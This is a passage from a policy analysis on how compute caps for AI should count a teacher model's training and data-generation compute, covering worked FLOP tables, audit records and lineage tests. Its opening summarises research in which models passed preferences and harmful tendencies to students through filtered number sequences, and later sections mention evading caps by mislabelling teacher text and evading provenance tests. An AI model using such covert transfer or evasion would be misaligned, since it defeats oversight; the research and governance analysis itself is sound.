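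In these examples, the useful content is visible in the text, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that data can also carry traits that no reader would notice. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Number sequences from a model with harmful tendencies also passed on some of those tendencies, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

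The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix describing how each output responds to each weight. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

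Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input was about. If the two models start from different weights, they have different matrices and the argument fails.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

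These experiments have limited relevance to a compute cap because the language models passed on preferences and bad behaviour, not skills such as mathematics. Cloud, Le and colleagues transmitted a skill in a toy experiment, where a small image classifier learned to recognise many handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on images of noise, even though those outputs were unrelated to digits. But the student copied numerical outputs rather than text, and it again shared the teacher's starting weights.

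So the results give little reason to count a producer's training when the new model has a different base. When the two models share a base, the new model's total already includes the base's compute through the inherited weights, and the question that remains is whether to add the producer's later training. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a 6e25 FLOP base, trains the first with another 1e25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and then trains the second on data the first generates. Filtering that data by subject matter would not reliably remove the first copy's influence, so a cap that counts producers should not exclude the 1e25 FLOP merely because the data looks unrelated to what the first copy learned.

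## Counting teacher and data compute in full, in part or not at all

When a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, a cumulative cap can count all, some or none of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The same choice applies to the compute used to generate the training data, which is usually smaller. One family of models, under a cap of 1e26 FLOP, shows how much the results can differ.

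### A worked family

A developer trains a base model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and then on 10 trillion more. A separate 500-billion-parameter teacher generates 4 trillion tokens, and the developer trains one copy of the base, the taught copy, on the best 1 trillion. Another copy, the sibling, trains on 2 trillion tokens of other text. The developer then averages the weights of the taught copy and the sibling, which takes almost no compute.

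| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base | 6 × 1e11 × 2e13 | 1.2e25 |
| Continued pretraining | 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 | 6e24 |
| Training the taught copy | 6 × 1e11 × 1e12 | 6e23 |
| Training the sibling | 6 × 1e11 × 2e12 | 1.2e24 |
| Writing the 4 trillion tokens | 2 × 5e11 × 4e12 | 4e24 |
| Training the teacher beforehand | 6 × 5e11 × 3e13 | 9e25 |

The base counts once, although the merged model descends from it through both copies. The teacher and the base have no ancestor in common.

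| What the rule counts | Merged model's total | Cap of 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Training along the inherited weights only | 1.98e25 | allowed |
| The same, plus generation | 2.38e25 | allowed |
| Plus generation and the teacher by its share of tokens | 2.65e25 | allowed |
| Plus generation and a tenth of the teacher | 3.28e25 | allowed |
| Plus generation and the whole teacher | 1.138e26 | forbidden |

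The teacher generated one trillion of the 33 trillion tokens the lineage trained on, so the token-share rule adds 1/33 of the teacher's training compute, or about 2.7e24 FLOP.

Counting the teacher's compute in full puts the model over the cap. Training and generation use 2.38e25 FLOP, which leaves 7.62e25 under the cap, so the model stays under it as long as the rule counts less than about 85% of the teacher's compute. For this family, counting a tenth or a half gives the same result.

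How the teacher's compute is counted changes the outcome for the merged model only if the cap is between 1.98e25 and 1.138e26 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. One sets the cap at 1e24 FLOP, one at 1e25 and two at 1e27. The merged model would exceed the two lower caps even if only inherited weights counted, and it would stay under the 1e27 caps with all of the teacher's compute included. The counting method would also make no difference for the EU's reporting threshold of 1e25, because the base model alone exceeds it.

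### Counting the whole teacher

The case for full counting is that a developer shouldn't gain by passing on a teacher's abilities as text instead of weights. If the developer had built the new model from the teacher's own weights, most rulebooks would have added the 9e25 FLOP, however much of it was useful. Full counting treats the text the same way, so nobody has to estimate what the student learned. It also stops a developer from resetting the count by starting each generation from random weights and having the previous generation write its training data.

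Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human applies full counting to an actual cap, but that cap is 1e27 FLOP, and the merged model would use only 11% of it. Full counting causes few problems when the cap is far above the training compute of the teachers people use.

Counting the teacher in full is much harsher at a cap of 1e26 FLOP. This teacher leaves 1e25 FLOP for everything else, and pretraining the base alone took more than that. The amount of teacher text hardly affects the total. Without the taught copy, the total would be 1.92e25 FLOP. A trillion tokens of teacher text, 3% of the training data, raise it almost sixfold, and a thousand tokens would still raise it to about 1.09e26. Small students would still fit under the cap with this teacher, but a teacher trained with the full 1e26 FLOP would rule out students of any size.

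It is also odd that the teacher is legal while the merged model, which used a little of the teacher's text, is not. The teacher has five times as many parameters, was trained with several times as much compute, and is probably more capable.

Developers could respond by training smaller teachers. A teacher trained with 7.6e25 FLOP would just fit under the cap if it generated the same amount of text with the same compute, and a legislature might welcome that result. Developers could also hide the teacher. A developer who falsely labeled the trillion tokens as text collected from other people's websites would cut the counted total from 1.138e26 to 1.98e25 FLOP. The more of the teacher's compute a rule counts, the more a developer gains from a false label, so full counting needs better enforcement than the alternatives.

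### Counting none of the teacher's training

If a cap excludes teacher compute, an inspector can check compliance from a single developer's records of parameters, tokens and chip-hours, without knowing how a foreign competitor trained the model that generated some of the data. The developer can also work out before a run whether it will be legal, which matters a great deal when the penalty is a ban.

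*Article IV*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, prohibits runs above the same two caps as the draft by Scher and colleagues. It doesn't mention teachers either, though its oversight agency can inspect the code and data for larger runs within the caps and pause a run if the model shows worrying capabilities. But a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond or ask for more time within 30 days, so this oversight depends heavily on the agency's staffing. If both caps were raised a hundredfold, to 1e26 FLOP for a training run and 1e25 for a post-training run, every stage of the worked family would pass, including the teacher.

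A rule can leave out the teacher's training compute and still count the compute used to generate data. In the worked family, generating the text took nearly seven times as much compute as training on it, so a rule that ignored both the teacher's training and generation would encourage developers to shift work from training to generation. Generation already uses substantial compute in some real models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in a 2025 post with policy writers from Google DeepMind that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as the model's pretraining budget. The post calls phi-4 an extreme case, but a developer under a cap that didn't count generation would have a reason to use even more.

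Even if a rule counts the compute used to generate the data, leaving out the teacher's training compute rewards developers for using unreleased teachers, which Pistillo and Villalobos call "incognito". The cap also applies to the teacher, which limits how much a developer can gain in one step. But each student can become the next teacher, and training each new student from random weights resets the total.

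### Two remedies from the debate on thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two ways to deal with teachers under the American and European reporting thresholds. They would cover any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however little compute the student used. The worked family doesn't trigger this rule, because the teacher's 9e25 FLOP is below 1e26. Under a cap, the rule would seldom apply because a lawful teacher never exceeds the limit. New York's abandoned distillation clause would seldom apply for the same reason.

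They would also lower the threshold for models that had a teacher, by as much compute as the teacher saves. They put this saving at up to about tenfold, which would take the American threshold from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP and the European one from 1e25 to 1e24. If a cap worked this way, the merged model's limit would be 1e25, and its inherited weights alone would put it at twice that. The base was over 1e25 after its first stage of training, so the developer could not lawfully have given it any teacher text.

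Counting a tenth of the teacher, by contrast, brings the merged model to only a third of the cap. Both rules involve the number ten, and it is easy to take them for versions of the same idea. Let S be the compute for the student, including generation, T the teacher's training compute and C the cap. The model is legal if

- divided limit: S ≤ C / 10, which is the same as 10 × S ≤ C
- discounted teacher: S + T / 10 ≤ C

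Dividing the limit is equivalent to multiplying the student's compute, S, by ten, while discounting leaves S unchanged and reduces the teacher's compute, T. For the merged model, the left-hand sides are 2.38e26 and 3.28e25 FLOP respectively. The two approaches give equal left-hand sides only when S is a ninetieth of T, which is 1e24 FLOP with this teacher. For any larger S, the divided limit is stricter.

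The formula for the divided limit doesn't include the teacher's compute, so a tiny teacher reduces the limit as much as a huge one. This can make the rule stricter than full counting. With a teacher trained on 1e24 FLOP, full counting leaves 9.9e25 FLOP for the student, while the divided limit leaves 1e25. The two are equally strict only when the teacher was trained on 9e25 FLOP. It makes no sense for a rule meant to approximate the teacher's help to leave a developer who uses a small teacher worse off than full counting would.

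Part of the problem is that the multiplier applies to all of the student's training, most of which did not involve the teacher. One could instead multiply only the compute spent training on the teacher's text. The taught copy's 6e23 FLOP would then count as 6e24, and the merged model's total would be 2.92e25. This seems more reasonable for this family, but it assumes, on poor evidence, that a teacher's influence is proportional to the compute spent training on its text.

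Pistillo and Villalobos defended their lower figures partly on practical grounds. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 1e24 FLOP, so regulators could have handled the extra reports. That is a fair point about a reporting threshold, but it doesn't help decide which models a cap should make illegal.

### The evidence for a factor of ten

The factor is based on the reasoning that a distilled model can be about ten times smaller than its teacher, so a developer needs about a tenth of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos extend it to two reinforcement learning techniques: kickstarting, in which trained agents show a new one how to do a task, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to speed up the training of the next. Their evidence combines quite different measurements.

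| Example | What the figure compares | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | compute of student and teacher (ChatGPT) | 10 |
| TinyBERT | size of student and teacher | 7.5 |
| DistilBERT | size of student and teacher | 1.7 |
| MiniMA | compute of student and teacher (LLaMA2-7B) | 50 |
| MiniLLM | compute with and without a teacher, at equal performance | 2.5 |
| Kickstarting | training steps with and without teachers, at equal performance | 9.6 |
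| Reincarnation | compute saved in matching the earlier agent | 10–15 |
| Reincarnation | compute saved in surpassing it | 2–5 |

The first four rows compare a student with its teacher. They show that the student was smaller or needed less compute, which would also be true of a small model trained without a teacher. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a tenth of the compute on the same data, however it learns. Measuring the teacher's contribution requires comparing the student with a model that performs equally well but had no teacher. MiniLLM's figure comes from such a comparison between language models, and the saving is 60%, or a factor of 2.5. The kickstarting figure does too, but it is measured in steps and comes from reinforcement learning agents.

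A distilled model can be much closer to its teacher in size than in training compute. DistilBERT is 60% of the size of its teacher, BERT, but Epoch AI's 2025 post reports that it took 3% of BERT's training compute and kept 97% of its performance. Its developers initialized it with layers copied from BERT, so a lineage cap would count BERT's training through the inherited weights even if it did not count teacher compute.

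Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge these limits by writing "up to" ten and noting that the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the best recent attempt to estimate how much compute companies save by training on other models' outputs. It examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up this way, and tentatively concludes that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, they did as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as models with several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was several orders of magnitude. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training,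 so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

The Qwen students also show how a legislature could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing the test.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

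The smallest student scores slightly below R1 on MATH but less than half as high on GPQA. Epoch AI also suspects that developers tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would make the compute savings look larger than they are in general use. A cap that divides its limit by ten would therefore apply a savings estimate near the high end of the evidence to every student.

### Counting part of the teacher

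A student model usually gains some but not all of the benefit of its teacher's training, so counting a fraction of the teacher's compute should track that benefit best. Counting any share above zero also stops developers from escaping the cap by starting each generation afresh. Suppose each model starts from random weights and uses 5e25 FLOP, including the compute its predecessor uses to write text for it. If the rule applies the lowest weight along each route, as suggested earlier, the following numbers of generations fit under a cap of 1e26 FLOP.

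| Share of teachers counted | Generations allowed |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Half | 3 |
| A tenth | 11 |
| None | no limit |

The difficulty is that nobody has measured the share. It isn't even clear that a single share exists. Suppose an untaught model would need k times the student's compute to perform as well. The teacher's training was then worth (k − 1) × S, and the share to count is

(k − 1) × S / T

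For the 9e25 FLOP teacher, the same saving implies very different shares for a small student and for one as large as the merged model.

| Saving (k) | Student of 1e24 FLOP | Student of 2.38e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7% | 40% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 132% |
| 10 | 10% | 238% |

A share above 100% would mean that the teacher's training saved the student more compute than it used. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for models that predict web text, ordinary training always did better than distillation when the teacher's training compute was counted. If that holds generally, distillation can cut a student's own training compute tenfold only when the student uses less than a ninth of its teacher's compute. The merged model uses more than a quarter, so its saving would be smaller. The finding may not hold for reasoning skills.

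Counting the teacher in proportion to its share of the training tokens requires no such measurement. An auditor needs only the token counts and the teacher's total compute. But the rule gives a random web page the same weight as a carefully chosen solution to a hard problem. If the developer had kept 100 billion of the 4 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, the teacher's share would have fallen from 3% to 0.3%, even though the remaining text would probably have been better. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. In the worked family, that many tokens would add about 1e22 FLOP to the total, a negligible amount.

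A fixed fraction has the opposite fault because it counts the same amount of compute for four billion tokens as for four trillion. But developers can't reduce it, as they can the token share, by selecting more strictly or mixing in other text. If legislators choose a fixed fraction, they should present it as a policy decision, not as a finding about how much students learn.

### Dividing a teacher among its students

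Companies often train one teacher for many students, and they naturally spread the teacher's training compute across them. Busbridge and colleagues allow for this in their formula for a student's compute by multiplying the teacher's training compute by a factor between 0 and 1, although the scenarios they compare use only 0 and 1. The factor describes how the teacher's compute is divided, so it can't serve as the missing measurement of how much a student learned.

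One advantage of splitting for a cap is that the shares add up to the compute the developer actually used, whereas full counting records the same 9e25 FLOP again for every student. If ten students split that compute, each would inherit 9e24 FLOP, and the merged model would come to 3.28e25 FLOP, the same as if the rule counted a tenth of the teacher's compute.

However, two students are enough to make the model legal. Each then inherits 4.5e25, and the merged model's total falls from 1.138e26 to 6.88e25. The other student can be worthless, so a minimum size for students would increase the compute needed for this trick but wouldn't prevent it.

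Timing would be a problem even for an honest developer, because the other students may not exist yet when the developer trains the merged model. The law would have to accept a promise to train those students, and a model that was legal when it was trained would become illegal if the developer later cancelled the plan.

### Whether the total still tracks capability

All of these options are based on the assumption that a more complete total is a better guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's 2025 post challenges this. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced better models. The post argues that developers have since come to rely on methods that improve models by widely different amounts per operation.

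Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. At its highest effort setting, o1 scored 77% on the hardest part of GPQA and 95% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. The added training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though o1 also spent longer on each answer. If the developer of the worked family did similar training with 1.8e24 FLOP, a tenth of the base model's compute, the total would rise from 2.38e25 to 2.56e25. That increase is smaller than the gap between any two neighbouring totals in the comparison above, but the added training might affect the model's capabilities more than any text the teacher generated.

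Counting more activities wouldn't fix this. According to the post, even if regulators included teachers, synthetic data and reward models, nobody understands well enough how much each contributes or how they interact. Some contributions add very little to a compute count. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 had models write whole training environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

The post still suggests using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny and then testing them. Its reasons are that companies roughly allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the biggest spenders. This is a good defence of thresholds, but a cap forbids a model before anyone can test it, so it needs a closer link between compute and capability than a threshold does.

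Some evidence suggests that the link between training compute and capability still holds. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined whether models could make up for less training by thinking longer when they answer. Longer thinking had diminishing returns in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given length. To reach 70% on the hardest part of GPQA, models trained with around 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with around 1e25 needed 111,000. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but these figures give about 14 times.) Training compute therefore still seems to limit how well models can perform, at least on these mostly scientific and mathematical tests.

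Ruiloba Portilla is less confident about a loop in which a model thinks at length, a successor of similar size trains on the results, and the process repeats. No public data show whether companies do this successfully. But the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so good training data is becoming much cheaper to produce. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change the number of operations, and part comes from smaller models, which reduce it. To the extent that smaller models are responsible, a rule that counts only the compute used to generate the data will record less and less of what passes from teacher to student.

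This is a reason to give the teacher's training some weight. It also suggests that legislators shouldn't spend long on the exact weight, since total compute is only loosely related to capability.

### Choosing a rule for a cap

| Rule | Capability tracked | Incentives | Checkability | Likely error under a threshold | Likely error under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | Misses what the teacher learned | Rewards private teachers and fresh starts | Mostly the developer's own records | A missed report | A dangerous model is legal |
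| Fixed share of teacher | Rough | Limits fresh starts | Needs every teacher's total | Small | Wrong in both directions near the cap |
| Token share of teacher | Ignores quality | Rewards small, highly selected datasets | Needs totals and token counts | A missed report | A dangerous model is legal |
| Whole teacher | Overstates most students | Favours smaller teachers, rewards concealment | Needs every teacher's total | Needless testing | A weak model is illegal |
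| Limit divided by ten | Ignores the teacher's size | Discourages any use of teachers | Needs only proof that a teacher was used | Needless testing | Most large students are illegal |
| Teacher split among students | Depends on how many there are | Rewards useless students | Needs a list of every student | Small | Legality changes after training |

Full counting is a reasonable choice for a reporting threshold wherever the records exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, and it is acceptable for an initial filter to catch some models that don't. If the merged model's developer had to test it because of the teacher's compute, the tests would show fairly quickly whether there was cause for concern.

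Under a cap, the choice depends on which mistake the legislature fears more. Scher and colleagues argue for caution in setting limits, since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and the harm from setting a limit too high could be enormous. A lower cap is a better way to act on that caution than full counting. A cap of 5e25 FLOP that counts a tenth of the teacher's compute would allow the merged model, at 3.28e25, and forbid the teacher. A cap of 1e26 that counts all of the teacher's compute would forbid the merged model and allow the teacher, which is probably the more dangerous of the two.

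Counting no teacher training is hard to defend for a lasting cap, because developers can reset the total with every generation. It makes more sense for a pause short enough to allow only one or two generations, or as a temporary rule while governments build up the records that the alternatives require. Partial counting needs those records as much as full counting does, because a share of a teacher's compute can't be calculated without knowing the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that would attach a verifiable receipt to a model's outputs, stating how much computation went into them. Text generated by a teacher could then carry a record of the teacher's total compute, but text that already exists would still lack one.

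For a long-lasting cap on capability, the least bad option seems to be counting a fixed share of the teacher's training compute and all of the compute used to generate data. A half is easier to defend than a tenth because it is close to the 40% that a 2.5-fold saving would imply for a student as large as the merged model. A half is far too high for small students, but even a teacher trained with the full 1e26 FLOP, and without teachers of its own, would leave each of them 5e25, which is more than they need. The rule would cause problems for students with large totals of their own. The merged model would be legal at 6.88e25, but a student that used 6e25 FLOP and learned from the same teacher would exceed the cap at 1.05e26, even though a student trained that heavily may have gained little from being taught. Its developer could avoid the problem by using a smaller teacher or none.

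## Records and tests that establish descent

To count half of a teacher's training compute, an auditor must know that a teacher existed and how much compute its training took. Both facts come first from the developer's records, which the auditor then tries to check independently. For inherited weights, statistical tests can now show, with very little risk of error, that two models are related. It is much harder to prove that one model was trained on text another generated, and none of the tests below measures how much compute went into an ancestor.

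### What an auditor would ask for

The basic record is a cryptographic hash of the weights at the start and end of every training stage. If the hash of model B's starting weights equals the hash of model A's final weights, the two files are identical, and an inspector can confirm this without taking a copy of either. A hash registered on a known date also helps to show which model came first. Hashes don't prove that the developer began training from the recorded file, but an inspector could check this by rerunning a short stretch of the logged training from a saved copy and seeing whether this produces nearly the same weights.

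The training logs should cover each stage separately. Erben and colleagues propose that providers record the cluster specifications, the measured efficiency of the chips, the duration of training, the model's structure and parameter counts, and the method used to estimate compute. These records allow two estimates of compute, one from the hardware and one from parameters and tokens. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach.

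That tolerance is far too wide for a cap. Their suggestion in the sample guidance to use the harmonic mean is also too lenient, because that average leans towards the lower figure. If the two estimates are 6e25 and 1.2e26 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 8e25, which is under a 1e26 cap even though one estimate exceeds it. Under a cap, the developer should have to explain the gap or accept the higher figure.

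Erben and colleagues admit that comparing a developer's own figures with each other can't expose false figures that are consistent. They therefore suggest using outside records, such as electricity use and cloud companies' billing data. Cloud records put an upper bound on the compute a customer could have used for training. They are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same firm. A European regulator also can't easily demand records from the data centres outside Europe, which are about 75% of the total.

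For each dataset, the developer should state who made it and when, which model wrote it if one did, and how many tokens that model generated and how many of them the developer kept. The developer should also keep invoices and usage records for any access it buys to outside models, so an auditor can compare them with the seller's records. If the seller won't reveal how much compute it used to produce the answers, Casper and colleagues suggest estimating it from the market price of compute. At the price mentioned earlier, roughly $7 million for 1e25 FLOP, a $1 million bill would correspond to about 1.4e24 FLOP, and probably less because the seller's price includes other costs.

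Casper and colleagues propose collecting all this in an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, any reliance on open resources, any claim that it only reduced risk, the estimates used, the calculation and the final figure. Under a lineage cap, the developer would also have to identify the earlier model that the activity built on, and to file the report sooner than under a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining, days to two weeks before it starts. Under a cap, the ancestry record has to be complete by then, with time left for someone to check it.

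### One ancestor's entry

The entry below shows how the merged model's record might list the teacher in the worked family. The rule counts half of a teacher's training compute and all of the generation compute. The chip figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ancestor | Teacher, 500 billion parameters, with the hash and date of its final weights |
| Link | The taught copy trained on 1 trillion tokens of the teacher's text |
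| Training compute | 9e25 FLOP |
| Source | Parameters and tokens: 6 × 5e11 × 3e13 |
| Check | Chip logs: 30,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, or 9.2e25 |
| Uncertainty | 10% either way |
| Generation compute | 4e24 FLOP for 4 trillion tokens, including 3 trillion discarded |
| Earlier ancestors | None |
| Added to the merged model | 4.5e25 + 4e24 = 4.9e25 FLOP |
| Outside confirmation | Cloud company's billing records |

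With this entry, the merged model's total is 6.88e25 FLOP. The teacher's 10% uncertainty becomes 4.5e24 FLOP at half weight, so the total could be from about 6.4e25 to 7.3e25 FLOP before the auditor considers errors in the other entries.

### How errors build up along a chain

The European Commission expects providers who rely on its 30% error margin for reporting thresholds to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A lineage cap that used the same margin would also need to specify what the 30% applies to.

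Suppose five models form a single line of descent, each stage takes 2e25 FLOP, and every developer's figure is too low by the full margin. The margin could apply to each stage's own compute, or each developer could apply it again to the running total that came with the weights.

| Model | True total | Reported, margin on each stage | Reported, margin on each running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e25 | 1.54e25 | 1.54e25 |
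| 2 | 4e25 | 3.08e25 | 2.72e25 |
| 3 | 6e25 | 4.62e25 | 3.63e25 |
| 4 | 8e25 | 6.15e25 | 4.33e25 |
| 5 | 1e26 | 7.69e25 | 4.87e25 |

In the third column, the true total is always 1.3 times the reported one. In the last column, it is more than twice the reported one by the fifth model, and the gap keeps growing. The reported total would never pass 6.7e25 FLOP, however many models followed, because 30% of that figure equals what each new stage adds. A 1e26 cap would therefore never limit this family.

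Random errors would distort the total less. If each of the five figures were typically off by 30% in unrelated directions, the sum would typically be off by 30% divided by the square root of five, or 13%. An auditor can't count on this, because developers who use the same formula or the same optimistic figure for chip efficiency will err in the same direction. It is safer for each entry to give a low and a high estimate of its own compute. Later developers add up the high estimates and must keep that sum under the cap, and nobody applies a new margin to entries already in the record.

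### Testing whether two models share weights

Fine-tuning mostly preserves the arrangement of a model's internal units, which helps models fine-tuned from the same base merge well and also reveals their shared origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a statistical test. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches line up by position. It gives a p-value, the probability of an alignment at least this close if the models were independent.

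*Independence Tests for Language Models* compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Llemma was among the related models, although it was trained from a descendant of Llama 2 and 750 billion tokens of training separate it from the original, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. A second version of the test also works on models of different shapes, but its p-values are not exact. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used in the pruned Llama 3.2 3B.

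Shared training data caused no clear false alarm. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random weights, and the p-values at four points in training were scattered as chance would predict. The lowest was 0.027, which would count as a match at the common 5% cut-off. For related pairs, the two main tests gave p-values below 1e-300, so an auditor can set the cut-off at one in ten billion and still detect these pairs.

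*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) tests whether models are related by comparing the tables they use to turn tokens into numbers. On a public benchmark, the method found every related pair at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while four earlier methods found between 37% and 99% of them. It also recognised pruned and expanded models in a separate set of 25. In one case, it identified SOLAR 10.7B as the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24.

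They also trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when their data differed, while models that shared only their data didn't match. A match therefore proves a common starting point, but that starting point may be only a set of random numbers. For a compute cap that would be a false positive, because random numbers took no training. A developer should be able to rebut such a match by producing the untrained weights that both models started from.

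Tests that compare what happens inside models as they process text are much more prone to false alarms. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried six methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from seven model families. Each method gives a similarity score, and 0.5 or higher counts as a match. The last two columns give the scores of two descendants of Llama 2 7B: Llemma, and a version pruned to 1.3 billion parameters and trained further.

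| Method and what it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs flagged | Llemma | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS: weights directly | 91.7% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| ICS: combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| REEF: internal activity | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| CREF: responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AttnDiff: attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
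| TrFP: how each layer changes the activity | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

(PCS can't handle one compressed format, so its figures cover 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.)

The three methods with high false-alarm rates probably fail partly because models trained on similar material develop similar internal activity. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of seven unrelated models with random ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so similar architecture may explain much, but not all, of the resemblance. The cut-off also matters. REEF flagged every unrelated pair here, but with the stricter cut-off in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it still found 63% of related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate.

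TrFP, the method Tang and colleagues propose, made no errors, which is encouraging. But the 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 pairings of families, so they are weak evidence of whether the true false-alarm rate is 1% or one in a million. If it is 1%, an inspector who compares a new model with 1,000 registered ones should expect about ten false matches. This is a good reason to prefer tests with p-values for any finding that could make a model illegal.

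The parents of a merged model are harder to identify. TrFP gave a merged Japanese model scores of about 0.8 with each of its three parents, well above the cut-off. But all three parents descend from Mistral 7B, so the merged model would probably have resembled any one of them even if its developer had left that one out. The test therefore identifies the merged model's family but not its specific parents, which are needed to calculate a lineage total.

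In a middle case, a company trains a small and a large model separately with the same methods and data. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, examined more than 110 pairs and found that earlier weight tests confuse such models with unrelated ones. Their measure, which follows the overall size of the weights from layer to layer, distinguishes both groups from models that share a base. An auditor should not take resemblance within a product series as proof of inheritance. The small model may have inherited no weights from the large one, or it may have been its student, and the training-compute totals would be very different.

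### Putting a family in order

A match between two models doesn't show which is the parent, or whether both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't answer such questions. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to infer which model is the parent from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants keep part of that increase. A child should therefore fit every task its parent fits, plus one more.

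Researchers built 25 family trees of seven or nine models. Their main method identified the right parent for 74% of models when they tested with the actual fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when they used similar examples that no model had trained on. Guessing that every model descended directly from the root would have scored 32%. The task was easier than a real inspection because the researchers knew the root, all the fine-tuning tasks and every model in the tree, and they excluded merging. A real inspector would often lack the intermediate models, which a developer may never have released.

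With access to the weights, a simple distance measure recovered every link in all 25 trees, but not which model in each link was the parent. Dated hashes can often show that. The tests, in turn, can reveal a parent that a developer left out of the record, because the developer can't easily explain away a match with a model that someone else registered earlier.

Broader family trees show descent only roughly. *LLM DNA* (2025) groups models by their behaviour and generally recovers known families and the order of their generations without using release dates. This may help an inspector decide where to look, but models can behave alike without one being descended from the other.

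### What outputs can reveal

If the weights are secret, an outsider can only query the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send two models random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They check whether the agreement is higher than with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real links. They warn that models with similar training data may produce false positives and that heavy fine-tuning may hide a real link.

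Zhu and colleagues saw the second problem in their own comparison. By one measure of their outputs, Code Llama differed more from its ancestor, Llama 2, than the first Llama did, even though the first Llama was trained independently of Llama 2. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only text from the suspect model and token scores from the source. But the test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to avoid detection, and states that distrust one another can't assume that.

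A developer can also plant a marker in a model in advance, such as an unusual pattern of answers that only the owner knows how to look for. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), such a marker survived fine-tuning on three instruction datasets almost intact and remained readable in most cases of moderate pruning. *EverTracer* (2025) reports weaker results for another marker, with a success rate of 72% after one kind of pruning and below 30% after three others. These experiments tested modified copies of the marked model, so they don't show that a marker would pass to a student model with its own weights.

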